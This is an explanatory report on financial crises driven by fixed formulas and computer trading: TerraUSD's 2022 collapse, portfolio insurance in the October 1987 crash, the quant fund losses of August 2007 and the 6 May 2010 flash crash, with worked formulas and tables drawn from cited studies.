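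Over the next few days TerraUSD swung between 20 and 90 cents. The further it fell below a dollar, the more traders could gain by swapping it for Luna. Between 11 and 13 May the supply of Luna rose from less than a billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price ended at about one ten-thousandth of a cent. On 13 May the blockchain's operators halted it, which stopped the swaps. By the end of that day Anchor had less than 2 billion TerraUSD left, each worth less than 20 cents. Two weeks later a new version of the blockchain opened without an algorithmic stablecoin, according to *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024).

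About 60% of TerraUSD coins were still in circulation when the swaps stopped, although anyone certain of the outcome would have left on the first day. Uhlig explains the slow collapse by assuming that the market might return to normal at any moment. Holders then weigh the convenience of keeping their coins against the chance that swaps will end, and each leaves at a different level of risk. Under this model, the data imply that most of those who swapped waited until that chance was high.

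The collapse also hurt other crypto firms, including the lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) documents that in Austria, institutions' deposits and withdrawals of bitcoin at crypto firms both rose sharply after 11 May.

### Who left first

Everyone could see the withdrawals on the public ledger, but large holders acted on them much sooner than small ones. Accounts with more than 10 million TerraUSD in Anchor had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 started nearly two days later and still had about half their money there then. The smallest depositors, with less than 1,000, kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps because they thought they were buying at a discount. On average, the largest accounts lost 26% and the smallest 76%.

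According to Liu and colleagues, the run went faster because investors could watch one another. The owner of the second account on 7 May, for example, prepared to sell hours in advance but waited until others had acted. This looks like behavioural herding, though following other sellers is sensible in a run.

The first account may have had non-public information. In February 2026 the administrator of Terraform's bankruptcy sued the trading firm Jane Street, alleging that it made the 85 million sale using inside information. Crypto Valley Journal's *Jane Street sued for insider trading in Terra collapse* reports that the firm rejects the claims and blames the losses on fraud by Terraform's management. Even if true, the allegation would explain one early exit but not the pattern across thousands of depositors.

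### What the reserve bought

In January 2022 Kwon had announced a foundation, the Luna Foundation Guard, to defend the currency with a reserve. By May it held about 80,000 bitcoin, and people rather than the program decided when to use them. Liu and colleagues value the defence at about $2.5 billion. CoinDesk's *Luna Foundation Guard Spent $2.8B Defending UST Peg, Third-Party Audit Finds* (2022) gives the auditors' higher figures of $2.8 billion from the foundation and another $613 million from Terraform. Locke (2022) reported that on 16 May the foundation had 313 bitcoin left, along with 1.85 billion TerraUSD that had lost most of their value.

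The purchases held the price up for about two days and let the earliest sellers sell for close to a dollar. But they drew down a reserve that could have covered only about a seventh of the coins. Traders knew roughly how large the reserve was, which gave them another reason to sell before it ran out.

A similar rescue had worked a year earlier. In May 2021 Luna fell from $16 to $4 and TerraUSD lost about 10%. There were only 2 to 2.5 billion TerraUSD then, and Terraform itself carried out nearly all the swaps into Luna and presumably kept the Luna instead of selling it. The American securities regulator alleges that a trading firm, since identified as Jump Trading, also bought more than 62 million TerraUSD in return for discounted coins. Jump has rejected similar allegations in a suit by the bankruptcy administrator.

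The public didn't know about this support and took the recovery as evidence that the program worked. In 2022, older accounts lost more than newer ones of similar size and sophistication, possibly because their owners had seen the price recover before. Kwon later received a 15-year prison sentence for fraud, according to Protos' *‘Bryce’s Secret’*.

### Compared with a central bank

Like a published policy rule, the program left no official to pressure. But it exchanged each TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, not an actual dollar, and deducted a fee that rose with the volume of swaps to discourage price manipulation. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) found that the fee reached 60% during the run, so a holder who paid it received 40 cents' worth of Luna. In the last days, the program's Luna price also differed from market prices by up to 70%.

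A central bank's promise to fix an exchange rate is also limited, because the bank can run out of foreign currency. In September 1992 Britain spent billions from its reserves and announced two interest-rate rises in one day to keep the pound's link to the German mark, then gave up that evening. The pound lost roughly 15% over the following weeks. It did not become worthless, since people still needed pounds for wages and taxes, whereas Luna had no comparable source of demand.

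In a crisis, central bankers can raise rates, borrow abroad, restrict withdrawals or abandon the exchange rate. Terraform's rule could also be changed, but the crisis diluted the votes of the people who could change it. Each Luna carried one vote, so buyers of the new coins were gaining control of the blockchain for almost nothing, and Terraform swapped TerraUSD for Luna to protect its own position. A central bank defending its currency usually raises interest rates to persuade people to hold it. From 1 May, a formula tied Anchor's rate to its reserve, so the rate would instead fall as the reserve ran down.

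The largest difference is in lending. The Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as a sound American bank needs to pay its depositors, and depositors who know this have less reason to run. The program could create unlimited Luna, but holders were selling Luna too, and Terraform could not create dollars. A foreign central bank that owed dollars could not create them either, though it might be able to borrow them from the Fed. Even an unlimited lender might not have saved TerraUSD, because Anchor depended on subsidies and would hardly have counted as sound.

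### Missing backing or automation?

Arguably, TerraUSD failed because it had no proper backing, and would have failed under human management too. Dai, another stablecoin run largely by code, supports this view. To create one Dai, a user must deposit about $1.50 of another cryptocurrency, such as Ether. This ties up a lot of money and limits the currency's growth, but Dai stayed close to a dollar in May 2022. In earlier years its price had often strayed, until it began to hold stablecoins backed by conventional assets, which also suggests that the backing mattered more than the automation.

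The limit on swaps is harder to interpret. Kurovskiy and Rostova argue that it caused much of the early damage, because high fees kept traders from buying TerraUSD and restoring its price. But the limit also slowed the creation of Luna. When Terra removed the limit on 12 May, fees fell, but TerraUSD did not recover. Kurovskiy and Rostova attribute this to Luna's unstable price, errors in the price feed and the delay before traders could sell the Luna they received. All three problems arose because Terra paid holders in Luna, so TerraUSD's lack of backing still seems the deeper cause.

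Automation affected how the currency failed. The program kept creating Luna however low its price fell. An official might have stopped at $10 or $1, although the people in charge actually made swaps cheaper. The program also had a better reputation than it deserved, because users did not know about a rescue before 2022. Anyone judging an automated system by its past performance needs to know how often people stepped in.

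The rule was also much simpler than the AI systems now spreading through finance. It was a fixed formula that made no forecasts and did not learn from results. A learning system might have stopped creating Luna once the swaps were making things worse. But it might also have concluded from the recovery in May 2021 that swaps restore the price, because the price data did not show the hidden support behind that recovery.

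## Portfolio insurance and the stock market crash of October 1987

TerraUSD relied on one company's formula, but in the autumn of 1987 many American pension funds and other large investors were trading by versions of another fixed formula, portfolio insurance, which required them to sell whenever share prices fell. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the 1987 fall portfolio insurance caused.

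### A put option made by a computer

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price. A fund with $100 million of shares and a put at $90 million cannot end up with less than $90 million, before subtracting the price of the put. In the 1980s exchanges did not offer puts that were large and long-dated enough for a big pension fund, so portfolio insurance imitated them. In option pricing theory, owning shares and a put is equivalent to holding a changing mix of shares and cash. A computer calculates the right mix at each price level, and the fund sells shares as the market falls and buys them back as it rises.

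Most of the firms that ran these programs, the portfolio insurers, sold stock index futures instead of shares. These are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. Selling them offsets losses on the shares, and it was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different stocks. For a program with a year to run, and if interest and dividends cancel out, the formula is

fraction to sell = N(−d), where d = ln(value of shares / floor) / σ + σ/2

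Here σ is the yearly volatility of share prices, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies the formula to $100 million of shares with a floor of $90 million and volatility of 15%, assuming that the market falls soon after the program starts.

| Total fall in the market | Value of shares | Fraction sold through futures | New sales at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
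| 0% | $100 million | 22% | $22 million |
| 5% | $95 million | 33% | $11 million |
| 10% | $90 million | 47% | $12 million |
| 20% | $80 million | 76% | $23 million |

A 10% fall makes this fund sell another quarter of its portfolio. That was close to normal practice at the time. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that a typical program called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio after such a fall.

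The protection costs about $2 million in this example, because the program keeps selling after prices have dropped and buying after they have risen. It also works only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If the market drops 20% before the computer's next trade, the fund has hedged only 22% of its shares and is left with about $84 million, well below its floor. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, names low trading costs and continuous prices as the two preconditions of every such program, and the crash undermined both.

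### From one firm to an industry

Mark Rubinstein, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, and Hayne Leland were finance professors at Berkeley. At the start of the 1980s they founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) in Los Angeles with John O'Brien. In 1982 LOR was the only firm selling portfolio insurance. The next year it agreed to supply its strategy to Aetna, a large insurer, according to a letter in Pensions & Investments (1983). *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance* reports that Aetna and other licensed vendors then advertised the strategy to their own clients. As share prices rose, nearly every big investment bank, insurer and brokerage brought out a version. LOR was still the biggest firm in a field it had "virtually invented", in the words of the Los Angeles Times article *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’* (1987).

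By October 1987, according to the Brady Commission, portfolio insurance programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year but only 2% to 3% of the American stock market. Pension funds that bought the insurance typically also moved more of their money into shares, because they expected to get out quickly if prices fell. Their buying helped push up share prices.

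The spread of portfolio insurance looks like adoption herding. Bruce Jacobs, a long-standing critic, called it a fad, and Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, treats it as one of several investor fashions that contributed to the crash. The evidence is only suggestive, since a useful product can also spread fast. But the strategy had never been used on anything like this scale during a crash, so the funds that adopted it in 1987 had little to base their decision on except a rising market and one another's example.

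A single fund could reasonably assume that its own sales would hardly move the price, but this assumption failed when many funds had to sell at the same time. Their sales were correlated because their programs were based on the same theory and reacted to the same index.

### The crash, day by day

The Brady Commission reconstructed the week from records of individual trades. The last column of the table gives portfolio insurers' share of the futures sales that the commission could trace, excluding sales by the exchange's own floor traders.

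| October 1987 | Change in the Dow | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 points (−3.8%) | $0.5 billion | 14% |
| Thursday 15 | −57 points (−2.4%) | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Friday 16 | −108 points (−4.6%) | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Monday 19 | −508 points (−22.6%) | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 points (+5.9%) | $2.8 billion | 38% |

The decline started on Wednesday morning, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and long-term interest rates rose above 10%. The same day, members of Congress introduced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets collapsed.

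The market had fallen about 10% by Friday's close. Under their formulas, the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares or futures, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Hedge funds and other active traders could guess that such orders were coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell because their customers wanted their money back.

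On Monday, portfolio insurers' selling reached New York's shares in two ways. When futures are cheaper than the shares in the index, index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings the two prices together. Some insurers also switched to selling shares directly. One client sold thirteen batches of nearly $100 million each before stopping at about 2 p.m. By then the exchange's electronic order system was so far behind that arbitrageurs could no longer rely on it, and many gave up. With fewer arbitrageurs buying, futures fell to about 20 index points, or nearly 10%, below the shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

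Futures had also seemed far too cheap in the first hour of trading on Monday, largely because many shares had not yet opened and the index still contained their Friday prices. Arbitrageurs nevertheless sold shares in response to this apparent gap. The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, found similar distortions at several other points over the two days. On Monday afternoon and again on Tuesday, investors who saw futures far below share prices took this as a forecast of further losses and did not buy. The Brady Commission called this the "billboard effect".

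On Tuesday prices jumped at the opening, and then the futures fell 27% in little more than two hours. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange stopped trading in them. Most portfolio insurers could then sell nothing, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The sequence suggests that the insurers' selling was holding prices down, but the halt had other effects that could also have raised share prices. It removed the futures price as a visible signal of further falls, and it left buyers who wanted cheap futures with only shares to buy. A series of announcements by large companies that they would buy back their own shares turned the market that afternoon.

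The danger to the financial system came from the payments that the trades required. Futures traders must cover their losses every day, and on Tuesday two large firms waited until after 3 p.m. for $1.5 billion that the Chicago clearinghouse owed them. Rumours spread that the clearinghouse had failed, and some banks cut back their lending to traders. The Federal Reserve had promised before the market opened that day to supply the financial system with cash, and nobody defaulted. The Brady Commission thought the outcome could have been far worse without that promise. It recommended circuit breakers, which the exchanges later adopted.

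Rubinstein reports that most insured portfolios stayed above their floors, though many did worse than their owners had expected. LOR's revenue fell by half immediately after the crash, but by 1990 a reworked version of the product was winning customers again, especially outside the United States, according to Fortune (1990).

### Mistaking a formula for bad news

Selling by formula feeds on itself, since each fall in price calls for more sales. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2%, and every 1% fall leads to insurance sales that lower them by a further k%. The total fall is then

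2% / (1 − k)

If k is 0.1, prices fall by 2.2% and the insurance hardly matters. If k is 0.8, they fall by 10%. If k is 1 or more, they keep falling until the insurers have finished selling or other investors change their behaviour.

Gérard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, the LOR founder, published a theory in 1990 that explains why k might be large. In their model, some investors have information about what shares are worth and buy more as the price falls, as Krause's lecture notes on a model of this kind, *Hedging and market crashes*, explain. Other investors lack this information and try to infer it from the price. If they know that a fall comes from insurers following a formula, they see a bargain and buy. Otherwise they suspect that somebody has bad news, lower their estimate of what shares are worth and hold back. A lower price can then reduce total demand, so the market can settle at either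 a high price or a much lower one, and a small piece of news may be enough to move it from the high price to the low one.

*Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports Gennotte and Leland's calculation that insurance covering 5% of the market could set off a fall of 30% if nobody knew about it, but only 1% if everyone did. The figures show how much secrecy matters in the model, but they are not an estimate for 1987, when insurance covered about half that share of the market. The theory is convenient for Leland, one of the product's inventors, because it attributes the danger to concealment rather than to the selling itself. It still leaves portfolio insurance with much of the blame, since the insurers' sales had in fact been anonymous.

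Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, trace the crash to the earlier rise in prices. In their account, portfolio insurers bought as the market rose, and other investors, who underestimated how much insurance there was, took those purchases for good news, so prices went too high. As investors learned the true amount of insurance in October, they reconsidered what they had inferred from the earlier buying, and prices fell.

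If ignorance was the problem, insurers could announce their trades in advance. Gennotte and Leland recommended spreading more information about hedging plans, and the economist Merton Miller argued that announcements during the crash might have brought in buyers sooner. The behavior of the traders who sold ahead of the insurers counts against this proposal, because they understood the formula well enough to predict the sales and used that knowledge to push prices down further. But they were guessing at a backlog over a weekend, and potential buyers needed time to work out what shares were worth. An announcement several days ahead would give buyers that time, but a fund whose formula requires it to sell within hours cannot announce its trades that early.

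### How much of the fall the formula explains

Defenders of portfolio insurance replied that the sales were far too small to cause a crash. Leland and Rubinstein pointed out in 1988 that on 19 October, when prices fell by about 20%, the insurers sold only 0.2% of the value of American shares. By the usual rule of thumb, selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by about 1%, so the insurers' sales for the whole week would explain a fall of 0.63%.

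Kyle and Obizhaeva argue in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) that this rule comes from individual companies and does not carry over to the whole market. An investor who sells one company's shares can find buyers among people who hold others, but when someone sells the entire index, buyers must take on more risk from the market as a whole. For their own estimate, they measured price effects in more than 400,000 large orders for individual shares between 2001 and 2005 and scaled them up based on the pace of trading. New trading decisions arrive about 225 times as fast in the whole market as in a typical smaller stock, so the same percentage of a day's volume represents a much larger shift of risk.

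In their benchmark stock, selling 1% of a day's volume lowers the price by 5 basis points. The insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares, or 67% of an average day's volume. The market's greater size multiplies the effect by about 9.25, and its lower volatility multiplies it by about 0.59:

0.05% × 9.25 × 0.59 × 67 ≈ 18%

After compounding, this is a fall of about 17%. Using volume and volatility from longer periods before the crash lowers the estimate to as little as 12%. The Dow fell 32% between Wednesday morning and Tuesday noon, so the insurers' sales would account for between a third and a half of that fall.

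The estimate is rough. For the crash of 1929, the same method predicts a fall of 46%, compared with an actual 25%. For the sudden drop in futures on 22 October 1987, when the investor George Soros sold a large position, it predicts 6%, compared with an actual 22%. The method is still far more accurate than the rule of thumb, which predicts about 1% for 1929 and almost nothing for the Soros trades. Kyle had also worked on the staff of the Brady Commission, which concluded that the insurers played a prominent part in the crash.

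Another objection is that prices fell around the world, including in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The American futures regulator's *Summary of the Final Report on Stock Index Futures* (CFTC, 1988) notes record declines on foreign exchanges too. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. This is good evidence that the formula was not the only cause, though it is weaker than it looks. A storm had closed the London market on Friday, so on Monday it was also catching up with New York's Friday fall. Some American mutual funds were also selling in London that morning to get ahead of New York. Tokyo and London then fell by nearly 15% overnight into Tuesday, in reaction to a crash in which portfolio insurers had sold heavily.

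If selling forced by the formula had been the only cause of the crash, shares should have recovered once it stopped. Instead, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, still 20% to 24% below its level on 13 October. Either investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth, or prices had been too high beforehand, partly because of the insurance. The formula explains the speed of the fall better than its final size. Without it, shares would probably still have lost a good part of their value that autumn, but not 22.6% in a day.

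## Quantitative hedge funds in August 2007

Hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses between 7 and 9 August 2007. Unlike the 1987 crash, these losses were hard to see in the share indexes, and the American stock market rose on the first two of those days. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) quotes press reports that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week and that the largest fund at Tykhe Capital, a New York firm, was down about 20% for the month. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, even one move of that size would practically never happen, so the funds' risk models must have been wrong.

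### Ranking shares by computer

A quantitative equity fund ranks hundreds or thousands of shares by measures that have predicted returns, such as how cheap a company is relative to its earnings or how its share price has moved in recent months. It buys the shares at the top of the ranking and sells short those at the bottom, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Many of these funds, called market-neutral funds, keep the two sides equal, so that when the whole market rises or falls, gains on one side roughly offset losses on the other. They earn only the difference between the two groups' returns.

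That difference is small, so the funds borrow. A fund with $100 million of capital might own $400 million of shares and be short another $400 million, for a leverage of 8:1 counting both sides. If the shares it owns return 0.1% more in a day than the shares it has shorted, it earns $400,000, or 0.4% of its capital.

Competing funds arrived at similar holdings without seeing one another's, which this report calls correlated behaviour. They searched the same price and accounting records for patterns and read the same published research. Many also controlled their risks with standard software from a few suppliers, including MSCI Barra and Northfield. Fund managers who had never built a model used some of the same measures, so the overlap extended beyond the quantitative funds.

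Traders call a position crowded when its holders could not all exit near the current price. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) calls the idea somewhat paradoxical because every purchase is also a sale. But those who sold to the funds had no obligation to buy the shares back at the same price when the funds wanted to sell.

Crowding also encouraged borrowing. As funds put more money into the same patterns, profits shrank. A simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.15% in 2006. A fund using it needed leverage of about 8:1 by 2006 to match the strategy's 1998 returns. The funds would all have been safer if they had all borrowed less, but each could gain by borrowing more while the others held back, and none could see how much the others had borrowed.

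### The simulated fund

Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo used their simulated strategy to work out what had happened. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

The strategy makes money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse, as they usually do, and loses when they continue. If a large fund spends several days selling its holdings, it keeps pushing the same prices in the same direction. The strategy's losses are therefore a sign of such selling, even if no real fund used exactly this strategy.

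The table shows the strategy's returns that week. At 2:1 leverage, each dollar of capital supports one dollar of shares owned and one dollar sold short.

| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Friday's rebound helped only the funds that still had their positions. Suppose three funds each start Tuesday with $100 million, leveraged 8:1. The first leaves its positions unchanged all week and ends with $96 million, but by Thursday evening its leverage has risen to 11:1, which its lenders may not allow. The second trims its positions every evening to get back to 8:1 and ends with $93 million. The third does the same until Thursday, when its managers become alarmed and cut its leverage to 4:1, and it ends with $84 million.

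Khandani and Lo inferred from this pattern that one or more large market-neutral funds had quickly liquidated their holdings. Share indexes rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the sellers were probably not ordinary investors leaving the market. Losses were worst among medium-sized companies, where such strategies work best because large companies' shares offer too little profit and small companies' shares are hard to trade in quantity. The price moves also reversed on Friday, when they should have lasted if bad news about the companies had caused them.

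The funds could have lost money even if their forecasts were good. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. These numbers are useless for predicting returns, but if one large fund abandons the strategy quickly, every other fund that follows it loses money. A computer that picks shares well can lose money in the same way if enough others pick the same ones.

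### How one fund's sales force others to sell

To see how the losses spread, suppose another fund's selling moves prices 3% against both sides of the fund with $800 million of positions. That is slightly less than the simulated strategy lost over the three days, measured the same way. The shares the fund owns are now worth $388 million, and buying back the shares it sold short would cost $412 million, so it has lost $24 million, nearly a quarter of its capital. Its positions still total $800 million, but its capital has fallen to $76 million, which raises its leverage to 10.5:1.

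To return to 8:1 leverage, the fund must cut its positions to $608 million. It sells $84 million of shares and buys back $108 million of shares it had sold short. That is $192 million of trades in total, or eight dollars for every dollar it lost. A fund at 4:1 with the same capital would have lost $12 million and needed only $48 million of trades, so doubling the leverage quadruples the forced trading.

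Now suppose that many funds hold the same positions, that prices move a further 2% against them when they all make this cut, and that later trades move prices in proportion to their size.

| Round | Price move against the fund | Loss | Capital left | Trades needed to return to 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $24 million | $76 million | $192 million |
| 2 | 2% | $12 million | $64 million | $97 million |
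| 3 | 1% | $5 million | $59 million | $41 million |
| 4 | 0.4% | $2 million | $57 million | $16 million |

The process dies out after the fund has lost about $45 million, nearly twice the original loss. If the first cut had moved prices by 4% instead of 2%, the second round of trades would have been as large as the first.

Portfolio insurance in 1987 also required sales after a fall, but those sales were set by a formula. In 2007 computers had chosen the positions, but the funds were under pressure to cut them because of lenders' limits, their own risk rules and nervous managers. Each fund that reduced its risk was acting prudently, but together they made Thursday's losses worse.

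The funds' risk models estimated future risk from records of past price movements. Those records contained no episode in which funds with the same positions all sold together, so the models could not account for that risk. The strategies had also been unusually steady, and managers took low volatility as a reason to borrow more.

### Why the index hardly moved

A market-neutral fund that closes its positions sells some shares and buys back others in roughly equal amounts. If an index contains two equally weighted shares, and one falls 3% while the other rises 3%, the index does not change. But a market-neutral fund with 8:1 leverage that owned the first share and was short the second would lose 24% of its capital.

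A supervisor checking index prices for signs of crowding would therefore have seen nothing wrong on Tuesday or Wednesday, when the simulated fund lost about 16% of its capital. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 2.95%. Khandani and Lo suggest this was partly because ordinary share funds were now cutting their risk too. But the same day the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds with mortgage investments, and central banks supplied emergency cash. That news could by itself explain the fall in the index.

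A more useful indicator is unusually heavy trading in the shares that the models rank very high or very low. In their follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested this indicator on the 1,500 companies in a broad American index. They ranked the companies by five standard measures, three of cheapness and two of recent momentum in prices or earnings. For each day, they calculated how much of the variation in trading among shares these rankings explained. The figure never passed 5% in the first half of 2007 but exceeded 10% in early August.

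The indicator's designers already knew which week it had to explain. The indicator stayed above 5% for the last three months of their data. They read this as a sign that funds were still unwinding positions, but a supervisor would have faced months of warnings without another collapse like August's. A 2007 Goldman Sachs study, which Khandani and Lo cite, found no obvious early warning signs.

### The search for the first seller

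The follow-up, which also used records of about 805 million individual trades between July and September, revised the earlier account. The unwinding seems to have begun in July, weeks before the three bad days. It then came in bursts, one from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. Price patterns in both bursts suggest that somebody was selling shares that looked cheap relative to the companies' book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in the accounts). On Monday the pressure was strongest among financial companies.

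The other change was among the buyers. Many hedge funds had taken over part of the work of market-makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, and vice versa. Unlike the exchanges' official market-makers, these funds could stop whenever they liked. Khandani and Lo simulated this business with a strategy that bets on price reversals every five minutes. Its average loss per bet jumped from about 1 basis point on Tuesday to 19 on Wednesday. For most of the five measures, the link between a share's ranking and its trading volume was no stronger than earlier in the week, so heavier selling does not seem to explain the jump. Khandani and Lo conclude that market-making funds had probably withdrawn. The link did strengthen sharply for price momentum on Wednesday, so selling may have increased as well.

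Investors with spare capital could have made large profits. A reversal strategy that took its positions at Wednesday's close and held them for five days gained 8.2% even at 2:1 leverage. Some of Friday's rebound may have come from new investors who saw this opportunity.

Nobody outside the industry has identified the first seller. Khandani and Lo thought it was most likely a fund or bank trading desk with several lines of business, which had lost money on mortgages and sold its shares because they were easiest to sell. The timing fits, because funds take several days to value their holdings after the end of a month, and July had been terrible for mortgage investments. Events in August 1998 are also consistent with this explanation. Russia defaulted on its debt that month, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered the losses that led to its collapse, but the same simulated strategy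 showed no sign of stress. Fewer firms then combined bond trading with this kind of share trading, the strategies had less money behind them, and leverage was probably lower.

But several managers may have decided in early August to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares. The price data fit both explanations. Supervisors could have looked for firms that connected the mortgage and share markets if a forced seller started the losses, but there was no such connection to find if ordinary caution at a few funds was enough to set them off. Crowding and leverage would have spread the damage in either case.

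Khandani and Lo call all their inferences indirect. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the funds involved may not have understood what was happening around them. Their simulated strategies used only American shares, and the database they used to measure the industry's growth lacked many of the funds in the headlines. The Goldman Sachs study offers some support from outside their data, because it found signs of the same unwinding in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe.

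*The Nature of Alpha* (2011) suggests that rising market volatility also contributed to the losses of 2007. It finds that most mainstream investment strategies lose money when volatility rises, whether or not their managers know it, so funds with quite different holdings could lose money at the same time. This is a weak explanation of the first two days, because the main index of expected volatility did not jump sharply until Thursday, and Khandani and Lo report heavy losses even at funds that should have gained from higher volatility.

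A more direct way to look for crowding is to compare the signals a strategy would generate with the orders that reach the market. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* does this for funds that trade shares on standard measures such as cheapness and momentum. If buying pressure rises in the shares a strategy favours and falls in those it rejects, many investors are probably following it. The method needs no disclosure of holdings and can work even when the index is flat. It cannot measure how much those investors have borrowed, which largely determines how much they will have to sell after a loss.

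## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow was down about 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). No news explained the fall or the recovery. In August 2007, losses had spread from fund to fund because the funds had similar holdings, but the programs trading on 6 May were doing different things. One was carrying out a large sale, while others were making markets or exploiting small price gaps. As far as anyone has established, the main programs worked as designed.

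### Half an hour in the index futures

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two American market regulators (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Worries about European government debt had already made traders nervous, and by 2:40 p.m. New York time the index was down more than 4% on the day.

At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset losses if shares it owned fell. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The company left the timing to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. It was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was completed.

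High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, bought many of the first contracts. Index arbitrageurs also bought them, and passed the selling pressure on to the stock market as they had in 1987. At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

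By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting to trade in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter and cancel orders but none executed. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level.

Some shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and their own risks. Without those firms, some customers' orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes, which are prices that market-makers post without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled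 over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Selling more because others trade more

Sellers have good reason to tie their pace to volume, because heavy trading normally means many buyers are present, and an order that stays at 9% of the total should then move the price only a little. The rule fails when the extra trading comes from intermediaries trading the same contracts among themselves. If a contract goes from the seller through nine fast traders to a long-term investor, it adds ten trades to the volume, although only one investor has bought it.

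Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute before somebody keeps it. Then

sales this minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × sales in the previous minute)

| Trades per contract (*m*) | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 3 | Sales in minute 5 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
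| 1 | 900 | 988 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 900 | 1,487 | 1,606 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 900 | 2,439 | 3,686 | 16 minutes |
| 15 | 900 | 3,755 | 8,959 | 8 minutes |

With up to 11 trades per contract, sales level off at 900 / (1 − 0.09*m*) a minute. With 12 or more, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one extra contract a minute later, and sales grow until the order is complete. Portfolio insurance amplified selling in a similar way in 1987, though in response to price rather than volume. The program took no account of price, so a lower price did not slow its selling.

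The example shows how the mechanism works but cannot show how large its effect was, because nobody has published how often a typical contract changed hands, and frightened investors also added to the volume that afternoon. The real order took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large program. Its staff had entered some of those orders by hand, and its algorithms had considered price and time as well as volume.

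### What the fast traders did and did not cause

The regulators drew on early work by four economists, later published as *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues). The economists had records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded most often and kept their holdings small. On the three ordinary days, these 16 did about a third of all E-mini trading.

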